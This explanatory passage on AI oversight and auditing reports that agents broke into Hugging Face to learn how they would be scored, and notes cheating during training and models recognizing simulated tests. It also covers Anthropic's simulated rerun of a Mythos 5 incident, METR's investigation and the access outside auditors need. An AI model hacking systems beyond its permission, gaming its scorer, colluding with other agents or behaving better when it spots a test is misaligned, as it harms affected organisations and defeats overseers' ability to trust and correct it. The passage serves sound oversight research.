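Bad conduct in a rerun is also hard to interpret if the model recognizes the test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

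The same summer, a much larger group of agents that OpenAI had been testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

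To find out why the agents joined, METR used AI agents to read the reasoning of 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The motives attributed to the agents are one model's interpretation of what other models wrote. The AI agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no specific example of the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

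The agents' actions better supported some conclusions. Some agents risked their own tasks in experiments to produce information for the others, which gives more weight to their written statements about helping the group. It doesn't establish why they helped, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have treated messages from each other as instructions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the behavior mainly to impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. On a rough calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This pattern doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. OpenAI also reviewed written reasoning from training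 and found that cheating had become more common as training went on and had sometimes earned rewards.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 continued despite strong signs that its target was real | Actions, in edited reruns | The reruns began partway through the incident |
| Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express | Activations | The tools can invent details |
| Opus 4.7 assumed a real company was a permitted target | Written reasoning, supported by actions in reruns | The model may not have written down everything that mattered |
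| Claude had no goal beyond its assigned task | Actions and written reasoning | Another goal might not have shown in these runs |
| Most OpenAI agents joined the attack to learn how they would be scored | Written reasoning | Another AI model interpreted it |
| Impossible tasks made OpenAI's agents more likely to look for other methods | Actions, across many tasks | Difficult tasks may differ in other ways |

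*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments that could test intent more directly. One is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching closely, then see whether it hacks less. If it does, it probably distinguishes between what OpenAI wants and what it can get away with. But it might also take the warning as a sign that it is being tested, so the investigators would have to measure evaluation awareness too.

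### Taking one kind of access for full scrutiny

METR couldn't run an experiment like this because it couldn't prompt the main model involved. OpenAI had shut that model down and restricted access to its weights for good security reasons, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. It could use these to study what the agents had done and written, but it couldn't test what they would have done if something had been different.

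An outside investigator with a small selection of records can also misunderstand an incident, even if every record is genuine. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts and took a name that kept appearing in the messages to be a phase of a project. On the third visit, it learned from a larger set of transcripts that the name belonged to an agent that had organized much of the other agents' work.

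OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published account. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The agreed questions didn't include how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A reader who learns only that "independent experts investigated" might assume they examined both questions.

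*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access, which lets them use a model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, examine what the model represents, and retrain it briefly to see whether it has abilities it normally doesn't show. With only black-box access, an auditor has to find each failure by trial and error. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the code, and the developer's own test results.

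Developers worry that giving auditors wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. They could work on the developer's premises, or use an interface that runs white-box tests and returns only the results, under legal agreements like those auditors sign in other industries.

The auditing games only partly support this argument, because the best tools in AuditBench were black-box. The stronger argument for white-box access is that some questions are very hard to answer without it, such as whether a model silently recognized a test.

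Outside evaluators get different combinations of access. Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5's behavior, while METR studied records of OpenAI's agents. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which anyone can use to check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning and actions, but not its claims about activations. Publishing documents to meet legal transparency duties doesn't give auditors access to the model itself either.

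Someone might object that separating the kinds of evidence is artificial, because researchers check internal findings against behavior. An overseer can't interpret an activation until someone has connected it to the model's behavior or inputs. On this view, white-box evidence is an indirect form of behavioral evidence.

Although the three kinds depend on each other, a calibrated instrument can still provide new information. People calibrate a thermometer at known temperatures so that they can use it where they don't know the temperature. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure of awareness on inputs that differed in realism. They could then find signs of awareness in transcripts where the model's words and actions showed none.

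Nobody has calibrated these measures on a model known to have developed a hidden goal by itself, and they may not work as well on such a model. The check must also be independent of the finding. If a description of the activations only repeats what the model has just written, their agreement adds no evidence.

Overseers can avoid many of these errors by choosing the question before asking for the access needed to answer it. The last column of the table lists evidence that people may mistake for an answer.

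| Oversight question | Evidence that can answer it | What may wrongly pass for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell what the agent is trying to do? | Observers' guesses after seeing part of a run, compared with its assigned goal | A legibility score from a simulated observer |
| Will the agent behave this well in real use? | Tests that it doesn't recognize, and records of real use | Good conduct in obvious tests |
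| Did the model recognize a test? | Activations, with a measure checked on more and less realistic inputs | Reasoning that doesn't mention a test |
| What caused this decision? | Reruns with the supposed cause changed | A plausible explanation |
| Does an explanation help people catch mistakes? | A controlled study that includes wrong advice | Users who say they trust or understand the system |
| Did the agent believe its target was real? | Reruns with different evidence, its answers and its activations, if they agree | Its own statement, or one internal signal |
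| Is the agent pursuing a goal other than its task? | Actions in situations where the two goals conflict, and interventions that redirect it | A probe that finds the goal's location |
| How did the behavior arise? | Training data, rewards and earlier versions of the model | Tests of the finished model |
| Did an outside audit examine all of this? | A list of the access, time and questions that the auditors had | The fact that an audit took place |
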